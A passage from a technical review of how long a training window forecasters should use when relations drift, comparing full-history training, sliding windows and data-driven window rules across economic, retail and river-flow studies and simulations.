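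Testing on 2022 alone probably wouldn't settle this, since the 95% confidence interval for that AUROC runs from 0.529 to 0.663. De Oliveira and colleagues had twelve test years, from 2011 to 2022. Comparing the four-year window with the full history in each of those years would be a much better test of whether the older transplants help, especially in the later years, when the two training sets differ most in size.

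## What comparisons found in economic, retail and other data

A quarterly economic series has four data points a year, while a large retailer records millions of daily sales figures. Old data should therefore be far more useful to the economist than to the retailer, unless the economic relation changes much faster than the retail one.

### Sixty US economic series

*The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series* (Bauwens, Koop and colleagues, 2011) compared simple training windows with models designed to capture structural breaks. It used 39 quarterly and 21 monthly US series from 1959 to 2011, including output, prices, employment and interest rates, and made forecasts from 1980 onwards. The main models predicted each series from either its own last value or its last four.

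The simple methods included training on the full history and on sliding windows of three to ten years. Ten other models allowed for change explicitly. Some let the coefficients change a little in every period, while others divided the past into a few regimes and estimated when each began. The regime models still use data from before a break to inform the forecast when there are few new cases. One kind favors new coefficients close to those just before the break, and another favors coefficients close to the average of all earlier regimes.

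No method was consistently the most accurate. For forecasts one quarter ahead, a break model had the lowest error in 33 of the 39 quarterly series. But the comparison included ten break models and only seven simple methods, so a break model would have come first in about 23 series by chance if all seventeen methods had been equally good. The best break model's typical error (root mean squared forecast error) was also only 1.3% lower, on average, than that of the best simple method. Bauwens and colleagues call this difference statistically insignificant, but their test divides the average by the standard deviation across series instead of by its standard error, so it could easily miss a small, consistent gain.

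The table compares the sliding windows with the full history, using the errors reported for each series. It counts the quarterly series in which each had the lower error one quarter ahead.

| Model and sliding window | Sliding window better | Full history better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value, ten years | 10 | 27 | 2 |
| Last value, five years | 4 | 35 | 0 |
| Last four values, ten years | 4 | 32 | 3 |
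| Last four values, five years | 0 | 39 | 0 |

The sliding window did worse than the full history more often when the window was shorter and when the model had more coefficients, as expected if variance was the main problem. A model that uses the last four values has five coefficients, so a five-year window of 20 quarters provides four cases per coefficient. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest a minimum of two to three, yet the full history still did better in every series.

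The clearest exception was exports, where the ten-year window cut the typical error of the last-value model by 21%. Most of the models that Bauwens and colleagues used to date breaks placed one in this series in 1978 or 1979, just before the forecasts began, so nearly all of the early training data predated it. For hourly earnings in manufacturing, the ten-year window cut the last-value model's error by 12%. But the model with four past values did even better when trained on the full history, and better than any sliding window, so the main problem was the last-value model rather than the old data.

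### When only the noise changes

Bauwens and colleagues found at least one break in about three quarters of their series. In *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change*, Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2011) found breaks in only six of 97 quarterly US series covering 1960 to 2008.

The two teams counted different things as breaks, which probably explains much of the gap. Bauwens and colleagues' models treat a change in the noise variance as a break, and in their examples the variance changed most, while the dependence on the last value was more stable. Eklund and colleagues tested only for shifts in the coefficients. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, the full history did better than recent data when only the noise changed. US series can therefore have many breaks and still be predicted best from long histories.

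A change in the noise matters more when a forecaster must also state how uncertain a forecast is. When Bauwens and colleagues scored each model by the probability it had given to values near the actual outcome, the ranking reversed, and simple methods beat the break models in about 80% of quarterly series and nearly all monthly ones.

In forecasts one quarter ahead, sliding windows did best in 21 quarterly series and the full history in eight. This is weak evidence for using recent data, because the comparison included four versions of the sliding window and two of the full history. If all six had been equally good, sliding windows would still have done best in about 19 of the 29 series.

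### Britain and the United States

Eklund and colleagues also studied 94 British series from 1977 to 2008 and found breaks in 33 of them. For both countries, they predicted each series from its last value and compared sliding windows of 40 quarters (ten years) and 60 quarters with the full history. The table gives the median ratio of the sliding window's typical error to the full history's, so a figure below 1 means the sliding window predicted better. The last column counts the series in which the ten-year window was significantly better or worse than the full history.

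| Forecast period | Ten-year window | Fifteen-year window | Significantly better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 1992–1999 | 0.974 | 0.984 | 18 / 4 |
| UK, 2000–2008 | 0.959 | 0.987 | 16 / 2 |
| US, 1975–1986 | 1.033 | 1.007 | 0 / 7 |
| US, 1986–1997 | 0.999 | 1.029 | 2 / 1 |
| US, 1998–2008 | 1.025 | 0.997 | 5 / 6 |

Training on recent data helped in Britain, where a third of the series had breaks, but generally did not in the United States, where few did. This fits the theory, but a forecaster at the time could not have used these break counts to decide how much data to train on, because Eklund and colleagues tested for breaks using the whole sample, including years of data that a forecaster in 1992 did not yet have. The British records also begin in a period of high inflation, so the sliding window may have done better mainly because it dropped a few unusual years.

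The typical gain in Britain was only 1% to 4%, but the gain from a short window can be much larger after a big break. Eklund and colleagues simulated series in which each value depended on the one before, and changed the coefficient that set the strength of that dependence shortly after forecasting began. When the coefficient went from −0.6 to 0.8, a 20-period window cut the typical error by 52% compared with using the full history, and a 60-period window cut it by 26%. When the coefficient changed by only 0.2, the 20-period window still did 6% to 8% worse than the full history. When nothing changed, the 20-period window raised the error by 9% to 12% and the 60-period window by 1% to 2%.

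Their paper also quotes a much harsher verdict on sliding windows, from Clark and McCracken's *Forecasting with Small Macroeconomic VARs in the Presence of Instabilities* (2006). Clark and McCracken tried 86 methods on 18 combinations of three US variables, each made up of a measure of output, one of inflation and a short-term interest rate. Across all of these, they found that sliding windows of 60 quarters "consistently rank among the worst", as do methods that gradually reduce the weight of older data.

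Sliding windows may have done worse here than in Britain because the models were larger. Clark and McCracken predicted each variable from past values of all three. With four past values of each and a constant, an equation has 13 coefficients, so a window of 60 quarters provides fewer than five cases per coefficient. Eklund and colleagues' model has two coefficients, so the same window provides 30 cases per coefficient. Clark and McCracken tested only this window length, so their ranking is evidence against fifteen-year windows for models of this size, not against sliding windows in general.

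### Retail demand

Retailers often refit their models whenever new sales figures arrive. *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) tested whether they need to, using data from two forecasting competitions.

| | M5 | VN1 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Ten Walmart stores, 2011–2016 | 46 retailers, mostly online, 2020–2024 |
| Series | 28,298, daily | 15,053, weekly |
| Forecasts | Next 28 days | Next 13 weeks |
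| Retraining | Every 7, 14, 21, 30, 60, 90, 120, 150 or 180 days, or never | Every 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 13 or 26 weeks, or never |

Zanotti used ten models, including linear regression, several methods based on decision trees, and five neural networks. Two of the ten took too long to run on the M5 data. All were global models, meaning that one model learns from every series in the dataset. The test period lasted a year, and each retraining used all the data up to that date.

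For forecasts of a single number, accuracy barely depended on how often Zanotti retrained the models. Models never retrained during the year lost less than 5% in accuracy compared with those retrained every week. On the VN1 data, retraining less often than every week improved accuracy, perhaps because each retraining adds some random variation.

A model that stays accurate for a year without retraining is evidence that the relation changed little in that year. If customers had begun to respond differently to prices or holidays, the model would have kept applying the old pattern and its errors would have grown. Sales themselves may still have changed. Many of the models take recent sales as inputs, so they can follow a product whose sales are rising without any change to the model, as long as the relation between recent sales and the next few weeks' sales stays stable.

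However, the test is not very sensitive to slow drift, because the retrained models also used the full history. Suppose a relation changes steadily and a retailer starts with four years of data. After a year without retraining, the training data are three years old on average. If the retailer retrains on all five years, the average age is two and a half years. Retraining lowers the average age by only a sixth, so the two models could perform similarly even if both were out of date.

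The experiment also can't show whether the retailer should drop its oldest sales, because Zanotti never varied where the training window starts. Testing that would require retraining on the same schedule with only, say, the last two years of data. Zanotti attributes the results to stable demand in both datasets and warns that they may not hold where the relation changes over time.

Forecasts of the range of likely sales went out of date faster. On the M5 data, their accuracy fell steadily, by up to 5% or 6%, as retraining became less frequent. On the VN1 data, accuracy improved at first but began to decline once the gap between retrainings exceeded about four weeks. As in the US economic series, the spread of outcomes seems to have been less stable than their average.

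A follow-up, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025), added 2,557 daily series from finance, industry, demographics and other fields. Without retraining, the global models again lost less than 5% in accuracy, and on the new series the neural networks sometimes improved. Zanotti also tested exponential smoothing and ARIMA, two standard methods that fit a separate model to each series. Both became steadily less accurate the less often they were retrained.

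One plausible reason for this difference is that a separate model may have only a few years of one product's sales to learn from, so each additional month improves its estimates, whereas a global model has already learned from millions of cases. Another is that individual products may drift in different directions, which would hurt the separate models but largely cancel out in a global one. Zanotti's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

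### River flow

Hydrologists predict a river's daily flow from rainfall, temperature and other weather data. This relation can change when people build dams or draw off water, or when the climate changes. Records for some rivers go back many decades, so forecasters have to decide whether the oldest data are still useful.

Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether older data improve predictions. In *Empirical Evidence of the Importance of Data Recency in LSTM-Based Rainfall-Runoff Modeling*, Yu and Tolson (2025) cite two in which longer training periods improved neural networks, and one in which discarding the oldest data improved predictions from conventional hydrological models. They point out that the first two studies had not examined how recent the data were.

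One comparison uses records from over 1,300 North American watersheds between 1950 and 2023. The same neural network is trained on equally long periods of older and newer data, for example from before and after 1980, to separate the effect of the data's age from that of its quantity.

*Rethinking Deep Learning-Based Rainfall-runoff Modelling for Data-Rich Hydrology*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, where Yu and Tolson work, gives results for 1,374 North American watersheds over the same years. It combines three experiments:

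- extending the training period backwards from recent years, to see what older data add
- extending it forwards from the earliest years, to see what newer data add
- moving a window of fixed length through the record, to see how much the age of the data matters.

Recent records were more useful than older ones. Adding older data to recent data brought limited gains and sometimes made predictions worse. A changing relation could explain this, but so could poorer measurements in the early decades, which would make old records less useful even if the rivers had not changed.

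The number of watersheds probably explains why the model could do without the older data. A model of a single river may need decades of records to learn from a few severe floods and droughts. Among 1,374 watersheds, some will have a flood or a drought in almost any year, and a year of daily records from all of them gives about 500,000 cases. These cases contain much less information than 500,000 independent ones would, because neighboring days and neighboring rivers are alike, but they still cover a wide range of conditions.

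The choice of training period may matter most for rivers whose flow people control. Tursun, Xie and colleagues (2024) found in *Streamflow prediction in human‐regulated catchments using multiscale deep learning modeling* that their neural network's performance was "extremely sensitive" to the training period in such catchments. A new reservoir can quickly change the relation between rain and flow, much like a structural break. Some of the sensitivity could also come from differences between wet and dry periods.

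### Speed of change and number of cases

The fields differ both in how fast the relation changes and in how many cases each year supplies.

| Data | Cases a year | Evidence of change in the relation | Value of older data |
|---|---|---|---|
| US quarterly series | 4 per series | Shifts in coefficients in 6 of 97 series | Usually helped |
| UK quarterly series | 4 per series | Shifts in coefficients in 33 of 94 series | Slightly harmful in the typical series |
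| Walmart sales (M5) | About 10 million | Little loss after a year without retraining | Not tested |
| River flow | About 500,000 | Recent records worth more than old ones | Helped little, sometimes harmful |

According to the random-walk formula given earlier, if one forecaster has a hundred times as many cases a year as another and the relation they are predicting drifts a tenth as fast, both should use the same window. Slow change over several decades can therefore make old river records useless, while a US economist with four cases a year may do best to keep data from before a real but modest break.

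The two Covid-19 datasets described in the previous section fit this pattern, since the sliding window won only in the much larger one.

If a retailer has millions of cases and the relation being predicted is stable, the start of the training window should make little difference to accuracy. The retailer can then leave out older sales to save computing time.

Online behavior probably provides many cases and changes faster, a combination that favors short windows. In Cai and Ye's experiment, newer training data helped substantially on only two datasets, one of which recorded shoppers' responses to special offers.

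Forecasting is hardest when the relation changes quickly and cases are few. The retail and river models suggest that forecasters can then add cases from other products or rivers in the same recent years instead of from the past. A small college could likewise train on recent classes from similar colleges, provided that the relation between students' records and their chance of returning is much the same at all of them.

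## Rules that pick one window from the data

Econometricians have developed several rules that choose the start of the training window from the data, so the forecaster doesn't have to propose candidates such as three or twelve years. They designed these rules mainly for regressions on a single series with one observation per period, such as quarterly inflation. Most of the evidence therefore comes from series of 100 or 200 periods, which have far more periods than a college's twelve classes but fewer cases in each.

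### Starting at an estimated break

The post-break rule estimates when the relation last changed and trains only on later data. To date a single break, the forecaster takes each possible date in turn, fits one regression to the data before it and another to the data after it, and adds up the squared errors of both. The date with the smallest total is the estimate.

Some date will always have the smallest total, even if nothing has changed, so the forecaster also needs a way to conclude that there was no break. Pesaran and Timmermann allowed for up to three breaks and chose the number using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The BIC penalizes every extra coefficient, so a break is included only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. If no break is included, the forecaster uses the full history. Otherwise, the forecaster uses only the data after the last break.

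The rule assumes that the change was sudden and that the relation has been stable since. It also needs enough later data to detect the break and fit the model. Small breaks are hard to find. When Pesaran and Timmermann simulated a small break after period 25 of 100, the average estimated break date was period 16, apparently because the procedure often found no break.

Very recent breaks are harder still. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, simulated a forecaster who tests for a break every period. After an alarm, the forecaster waits five periods, then gradually moves from a model fitted to the full history to one fitted only to data since the alarm. This method never did worse than using the full history, but it improved forecasts only a little. After the change from −0.6 to 0.8 described earlier, it cut the typical error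 by 8%, compared with 52% for a sliding window of 20 periods.

### Adding back some older data

The trade-off rule starts from the same estimated break date but may keep some older data. The forecaster estimates the coefficients and the noise on each side of the break, puts these estimates into the error formula given earlier, and keeps the number of pre-break cases that minimizes the calculated error.

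This rule needs the size of the break as well as its date, and it tends to overestimate the size. On average, the square of the estimated break exceeds the square of the true break by the variance of the estimate. In the earlier example with 30 old cases, 10 new ones and a break of 0.3, the true square is 0.09 but the estimated square averages 0.22, even if the forecaster knows the date. With 0.22, the formula would add about three old cases instead of the best number, 13. Searching for the date makes the problem worse, because the search tends to pick a date where the data before and after happen to look very different.

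### Cross-validation

Cross-validation doesn't require an estimate of the break. For a series of 100 periods, Pesaran and Timmermann's version has four steps:

1. Hold out the last 25 periods.
2. For each possible start date, forecast every held-out period using the data from that start date up to the period before.
3. Average the squared errors for each start date.
4. Choose the start date with the lowest average and refit the model on all the data from then on.

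The start date stays fixed while the window grows, whereas the backtest described earlier compared windows of fixed length. The rule assumes that the start date that worked best for the held-out periods is also best for the next forecast. The forecaster has to choose how many periods to hold out, since using too many may favor a start date that suited an earlier relation, and using too few makes the result depend heavily on chance.

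In a variant, the forecaster first estimates the break date and then considers only start dates no later than the break. This keeps all the usable data from after it.

The table shows how the rules performed in Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations of 100 periods. Each figure is a rule's mean squared forecast error divided by the mean squared forecast error from training on the full history. None of the rules used the true break date as an input.

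| What changed, and when | Post-break | Trade-off | Cross-validation | Cross-validation up to the estimated break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.017 | 1.017 | 1.032 | 1.006 |
| Dependence on the last value, large fall after period 50 | 0.486 | 0.500 | 0.469 | 0.464 |
| The same fall after period 75 | 0.479 | 0.531 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Effect of the other input, small rise after period 50 | 0.862 | 0.868 | 0.833 | 0.859 |
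| Noise only, standard deviation up from 1 to 4 after period 75 | 1.207 | 1.191 | 1.030 | 1.017 |

All four rules lost little accuracy when nothing changed and gained a lot when a coefficient changed in the middle of the series. When a coefficient changed, the trade-off rule was no better than starting at the break, as was also true with a known break date. When only the noise changed, it was slightly better than starting at the break, but using the full history was better than both.

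Cross-validation did much worse when the break came late. Pesaran and Timmermann partly blamed poor estimates of the break date, but when they gave the rule the true date, its error was still 0.777 times the error from using the full history. The limit on how late a window can start explains the result better. With 25 periods held out and at least 10 needed to fit the first model, the latest possible start is period 65, so every candidate window includes about ten periods from before the break.

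Pesaran and Timmermann consider cross-validation up to an estimated break generally more robust. Their table supports this for breaks in the middle of a series but not for late ones. A longer series helps the rules that estimate a break date. With no break, lengthening the series to 200 periods cut the post-break rule's loss from 1.7% to 0.2%, but cut the loss of ordinary cross-validation only from 3.2% to 2.0%.

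### Why cross-validation is noisy when drift is mild

Suppose two start dates lead to different forecasts, one exactly right and the other off by 0.3 standard deviations of the noise. The expected difference in squared error is 0.09. Over a few held-out periods, chance can easily reverse it:

| Error of the worse forecast | Worse forecast wins, 10 periods held out | Worse forecast wins, 25 periods held out |
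|---|---|---|
| 0.3 standard deviations | 32% | 23% |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 44% | 40% |

When the relation drifts only mildly, models trained from different start dates make similar forecasts, so the curve of error against start date is nearly flat, and chance largely determines where its lowest point falls.

The lowest point of the error curve also tends to be at one end of the range. Hirano and Wright found that under random-walk drift, cross-validation often chose either the full history or the shortest window allowed. A likely reason is that neighboring start dates share nearly all their data, so their errors tend to move together, and chance tilts the whole curve so that it is lowest at one end.

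Having many cases in each period reduces this problem. Suppose a college holds out three classes to compare an accurate estimate of the return rate with one that is off by four percentage points. With 20 students a year, the worse estimate scores better in about 37% of samples. With 2,000 a year, it almost never does if the students' outcomes are independent. An event that affects a whole class, such as a local factory closing, makes the comparison less reliable.

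One remedy, used by Li and colleagues, is to drop older data only when the estimate from a longer window fits recent data worse than the estimate from a shorter one by more than a threshold. In their example, the forecaster averages either the last 250 days or all 500, and the mean may have changed after day 250. Because the 500-day average lies halfway between the averages of the two halves, its mean squared error on the last 250 days exceeds that of the 250-day average by a quarter of the squared gap between those two averages. If this excess is above the threshold, the forecaster uses only the last 250 days.

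The threshold has to be fairly high. If the forecaster set it at the point where the two windows forecast equally well, they would drop good data by chance alone in about a third of samples.

### Laplace cross-validation

Hirano and Wright's remedy is to average the start dates instead of choosing the one with the lowest error. They give each start date h the weight

exp(−C(h)/(2s²))

where C(h) is the sum of its squared errors over the held-out periods and s² is the estimated noise variance. The weighted average of the dates is then the start of a single training window. They call this Laplace cross-validation.

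Suppose windows starting in periods 1, 41 and 81 have error sums of 12, 11 and 10, with a noise variance of 1. Their weights are in the ratio 0.37 : 0.61 : 1, so the weighted average start is period 54. Ordinary cross-validation would choose the window starting in period 81, even though its lower error could easily be due to chance.

The method needs no break date and assumes no particular form of drift, but it does assume that a date between two plausible start dates is a reasonable compromise. This is often true when change is gradual but can be badly wrong after a sudden break. If the relation broke after period 80 and the real choice is between starting at period 1 and period 81, starting at period 54 includes 27 outdated periods. If nothing has changed, all start dates do about equally well, so the average start date falls near the middle of the series and the forecaster discards nearly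 half of the good data.

### Matching an estimate of the current relation

Inoue and colleagues designed their procedure for relations that change smoothly:

1. Test whether the coefficients are constant, at the 5% level. If the test does not reject, use the full history.
2. If it does, choose an initial window by cross-validation.
3. On this window, fit a regression in which each coefficient can change along a straight line over time. The values at the end of the line are the "local linear" estimate of the current relation.
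4. Fit an ordinary regression to each candidate window, and choose the window whose prediction for the case at hand is closest to the prediction from the local linear estimate.

In the version Inoue and colleagues mainly report, the candidate windows for a series of 100 periods run from about 32 to 86 periods. The local linear estimate follows a trend better than an ordinary regression, but it has twice as many coefficients, so it can be erratic. They use it only to choose the window, not to make the forecast. Their procedure also works for forecasts several periods ahead.

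The theory requires the initial window to be much longer than the one finally chosen. Cross-validation doesn't guarantee this, so its noise can carry over into the final choice. Inoue and colleagues warn that the procedure may do worse with many inputs, because it uses one window for coefficients that may change in different ways. They also warn that it isn't designed for outliers.

They ran simulations of 100 periods and divided each method's typical error by the typical error from using the full history. When the mean rose steadily throughout, the ratio was 0.588 for their procedure, 0.599 for cross-validation and 0.663 for the post-break rule. When the dependence on the previous value fell sharply after period 75, the post-break rule did best, with a ratio of 0.708, compared with 0.832 for their procedure and 0.909 for cross-validation. When a fall of the same size came at period 95, the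 post-break rule's error was 6% higher than the full history's, while their procedure's was still 8% lower.

*Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) extends the method to models whose inputs are factors, a few summary variables estimated from many series. In simulations, the method's typical error was close to that of training on the full history when nothing changed, and at least 28% lower after a break or under smooth change.

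### US output growth and inflation

Inoue and colleagues also forecast US output growth and inflation from 1984 to 2014, comparing their procedure with a fixed window of 40 quarters. For output growth one quarter ahead, their procedure lowered the typical error by between 1.3% and 7.7% in most models. The reduction was 5.0% in the simplest model, which used only the previous quarter's growth.

The rule hardly helped forecasts of inflation. One quarter ahead, errors were within about 2% of those from the fixed window. Two years ahead, the simplest model's error was 5.5% higher than with the fixed window. Some longer forecasts improved, such as those using employment to predict inflation over three years, where the error fell by 8.8%. Inoue and colleagues suggest that the results for inflation and output growth differ because the relations they used to predict output growth were unstable, while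 those for inflation were mostly stable.

Inoue and colleagues compared their procedure with a ten-year window and with other methods, but not with the full history, so these results don't show that it beats the full history. Some of its gain over the ten-year window may have come from using more than ten years of data. In their results, ordinary cross-validation had a lower error than their procedure in 20 of the 28 models that used an additional variable to predict output growth one quarter ahead. Several of those variables are near-duplicates, such as an interest rate before and after adjusting for inflation, so these 20 results are weaker evidence than 20 independent results would be. In the three models that used only past growth, their procedure did better than cross-validation.

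### The rules compared

Hirano and Wright simulated all these rules on series of 100 periods, in which the forecaster predicts a mean that may change. They held out only the last ten periods for cross-validation. The table gives the excess error multiplied by 100, so the full history scores 1 when nothing changes. They did not simulate the full history, but its scores can be calculated from the design. The sizes of breaks and steps are measured in standard deviations of the noise.

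| What happens to the mean | Full history | Post-break (BIC) | Trade-off | Cross-validation | Laplace | Inoue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Break of 1 after period 50 | 26 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 6.5 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Break of 1 after period 75 | 57 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 7.6 | 16.7 | 9.1 |
| Random walk, steps of 0.01 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
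| Random walk, steps of 0.05 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Random walk, steps of 0.10 | 35 | 15.6 | 15.3 | 11.8 | 15.5 | 14.3 |
| Two random jumps on average | 7.1 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 5.2 |

The trade-off rule here always assumes one break, so it does badly when there is none. In the same simulations, starting the training window at one estimated break, without allowing for no break, scored 5.4 when nothing changed, the worst result of any of these rules in that case.

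Every rule did worse than the full history when the random-walk steps were 0.01, but better when they were 0.05. Cross-validation did best when the drift was fast, scoring about as well as the best fixed window, which a forecaster could choose only by knowing the speed of the drift. Laplace cross-validation suited mild or irregular change, but its error after a late break was more than twice that of ordinary cross-validation.

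The errors in these simulations were independent from one period to the next. Hirano and Wright repeated the simulations with errors that persisted, so that periods above the mean tended to follow one another. With no change in the mean, the post-break rule's score rose from 1.4 to 4.6, because a run of high values looks much like a break. The score for Laplace cross-validation rose only to 2.6, and the score for Inoue and colleagues' procedure fell to 2.4. A forecaster whose errors come in long runs should therefore be wary of estimated breaks.

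### Little gain on 210 real series

In the simulations, the rules added little error when the relation did not change. Even cross-validation added only about 3% to the total error, whereas ignoring a large break can add more than 50%. But this difference matters only if large breaks are common enough.

Hirano and Wright tested the rules on 210 quarterly US series from 1959 to 2017, predicting each series from its last value. The table gives the typical error relative to the error from training on the full history.

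| Rule | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| One estimated break, always assumed | 1.037 | 1.032 |
| Trade-off | 1.026 | 1.019 |
| Cross-validation | 1.017 | 1.021 |
| Inoue and colleagues | 1.003 | 1.011 |
| Post-break, number of breaks chosen by BIC | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Laplace cross-validation | 0.995 | 1.004 |

No rule improved the forecast for the median series. The BIC found no break in 68% of the series, so the post-break rule used the full history for these. The rule gave the best forecasts for nearly half of all the series, but this success came largely from using the full history. Laplace cross-validation had the lowest average error, but the gain was only half a percent.

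The choice of rule mattered more when Hirano and Wright predicted changes in inflation from unemployment and past inflation. For forecasts four quarters ahead, the typical error with Laplace cross-validation was 8% lower than with ordinary cross-validation on one price index, and 16% lower on another that excludes food and energy. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the two rules did about equally well. Hirano and Wright did not report results from training on the full history for this application, so we can't tell whether either rule improved on it.

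### An order of preference

*High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) concludes that for choosing a window or weights, "no fully satisfactory procedure seems to be available". The evidence still supports a rough order:

1. **Start with the full history.** It is the safer default if there are few periods, if the model has many coefficients for the number of cases, or if the estimated change is small. It is also safer if only the noise seems to have changed, or if the rules choose very different windows with similar errors.
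2. **If a known event probably changed the relation, try starting there.** This avoids having to estimate the date. The forecaster should check that the estimated change is large and that there are enough cases since the event to fit the model.
3. **If the data point to a large, sudden break at an unknown date, use the post-break rule,** with a criterion that can also find no break. The trade-off rule is rarely worth the extra estimation.
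4. **If the relation seems to change gradually or irregularly, use Laplace cross-validation or Inoue and colleagues' procedure.** Laplace cross-validation is a poor choice if there may have been a large break near the end of the series.
5. **Use ordinary cross-validation if drift is clearly fast or each held-out period has many cases.**

A college with twelve classes has too few periods to apply most of these rules as designed. Holding out a quarter of its history would give it only three classes to test on, and the college could hardly tell a smooth change from a sudden one. It would do better to compare the full history with one or two windows chosen in advance, and to keep the full history unless a shorter window predicts clearly better.

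## Choosing the window and the model together

With the rules in the previous section, the forecaster picks a model first and then chooses a window for it, but the best window depends on the model. A random forest can fit patterns that a linear regression misses, but it needs more cases to do so. If each year supplies a fixed number of cases, the forecaster can only get more by going further back, which means training the random forest on more outdated data.

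In a linear regression, the variance of the predictions is roughly proportional to the number of coefficients. If the relation changes steadily, the squared bias grows as the square of the window length. Other things being equal, the best window length therefore grows as the cube root of the number of coefficients. A college that moves from a model with 10 coefficients to one with 80 should double its window, say from three years to six.

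### Complexity and drift

Learning theory has a similar result for models that sort cases into two classes. Suppose the distribution of the data changes by at most D from one case to the next, and the forecaster fits a model of complexity d to the latest n cases. Complexity here is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that models of this type can split into two classes in every possible way. For a linear classifier, it equals the number of coefficients. Apart from constants, the model's error rate exceeds that of the best model of the same type by at most

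√(d/n) + n·D

The first term is the estimation error, which falls as cases are added. The second is the drift, on the pessimistic assumption that every change goes in the same direction. With both constants set to 1, the sum is smallest at

n = (d/(4D²))^(1/3)

and its value there is proportional to (d·D)^(1/3). Making the model eight times as complex doubles both the best window and the error. If the drift is eight times as fast, the best window shrinks to a quarter and the error again doubles.

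In *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, Mazzetto and Upfal credit this error rate to Long (1998) and note that no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift* (2024) derives the same dependence on D for prediction intervals, where the best window is of order D^(−2/3).

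### Three sources of error

This result compares a model only with others of the same type, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a forecaster gives up by choosing a simple type. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, revised in 2026, add that loss. They prove that, apart from constants, a model's excess error is at most the sum of three parts:

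| Part | What it measures | More flexible model | Longer window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecification | How far the best model of this type falls short of the best possible forecast | Falls | No effect |
| Estimation uncertainty | Error from fitting the model to a limited number of cases | Rises | Falls |
| Drift | Largest difference between the current distribution and that of any period in the window | No direct effect | Rises |

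They measure drift by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. They also prove that no method can avoid an error of about this size in the worst case. The bound explains the trade-off, but the forecaster can't use it to choose a window because the size of the drift is unknown.

Their example has one input, and one case arrives each period. The true relation is a straight line plus a small wave, and the line's slope changes by D each period. A linear model can't fit the wave, which adds an error equal to the square of the wave's height, but its estimation error falls as 1/n. A flexible model can fit the wave, but its estimation error falls only as 1/n^(2/3). The error from drift is about n·D for both models. The table sets all constants to 1 and the wave's height to 0.1.

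| D | Linear model, best window | Error | Flexible model, best window | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.030 | 197 | 0.049 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.012 | 3,121 | 0.008 |

The linear model is more accurate when drift is fast, and the flexible one when drift is slow. In the second row, training the flexible model on the linear model's window of 1,000 cases would raise its error to 0.011 and remove most of its advantage. A forecaster who compares the two models on a single window can therefore pick the wrong one.

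Capponi and colleagues also compared simple and flexible models on US stock returns, using records that begin in September 1987. They trained a ridge regression (a linear model with shrunken coefficients) and a random forest on the latest 64 months, and a second random forest on the full history. In each of the three recessions from 1990 to 2009, the regression beat the full-history forest in more than half of 17 industries.

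This comparison changes the model and the window at the same time, and it lacks a regression trained on the full history. In 1990 the records covered less than 64 months, so all three models trained on the same data. The regression's success that year is evidence that a simple model does better with few cases, but it doesn't show whether training on old data helps. The evidence on window length is clearer in 1994, 1996 and 2003, when the forest trained on 64 months beat the full-history forest in at least half of the industries.

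### Doubling the window until a test fails

The formulas above require the speed of drift, which forecasters rarely know. Mazzetto and Upfal find a window without it:

1. Start with only the latest case, so n = 1.
2. Compare the latest n cases with the latest 2n. For every model of the chosen type, work out the difference between its average errors on the two sets, and take the largest difference.
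3. If chance could explain this difference, double n and repeat. Otherwise, stop and train on the latest n cases.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the forecaster can make the comparison in step 2 by fitting one model. They reverse the outcomes of the newest n cases, leave the n cases before them unchanged, and fit the model to all 2n. If nothing has changed, the reversed outcomes contradict the others, and no model should get much more than half of the 2n cases right. A better fit indicates a larger change.

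The resulting error is within a constant factor of the lowest error bound that a forecaster who knew the drift could guarantee. If there has been no drift, the method will usually train on more than half of the data. Fixing the window in advance, based on an upper limit on the drift, would discard good data whenever the real drift is slower than that limit.

The published thresholds are very conservative. With standard constants and a 5% chance of failure, the method would not detect a drop in a single return rate from 80% to 70% until more than 100,000 students had entered after it. The proof shows how the error scales with drift and complexity, but a college would need a much lower threshold.

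### Taking the longest window that no shorter one contradicts

In *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Huang and Wang compare each window with every shorter one, using the threshold test described in the previous section. They reject the longer window if its model does much worse on the shorter window's data. They then train on the longest window that passes every comparison, a procedure they call "expansion until proven guilty".

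For squared errors, the allowed loss of accuracy is proportional to the number of coefficients divided by the number of cases in the shorter window. It includes a logarithmic factor to account for repeated testing. When the shorter window has few cases, its estimates are noisy, so the longer window is rejected only if the loss of accuracy is large.

Suppose a college admits 200 students with high grades each year and wants to estimate their return rate. From newest to oldest, the rates in eight classes are 70%, 71%, 69%, 72%, 78%, 79%, 80% and 79%. The college tries windows of one, two, four and eight classes. When the forecast is just an average, the loss of accuracy is the squared difference between the two windows' averages. The college rejects a longer window if the averages differ by more than two standard errors of the shorter window's average.

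| Window | Average return rate | Gap allowed | Gap from the eight-class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 class | 70.0% | 6.5 points | 4.75 points |
| 2 classes | 70.5% | 4.6 points | 4.25 points |
| 4 classes | 70.5% | 3.2 points | 4.25 points |
| 8 classes | 74.75% | – | – |

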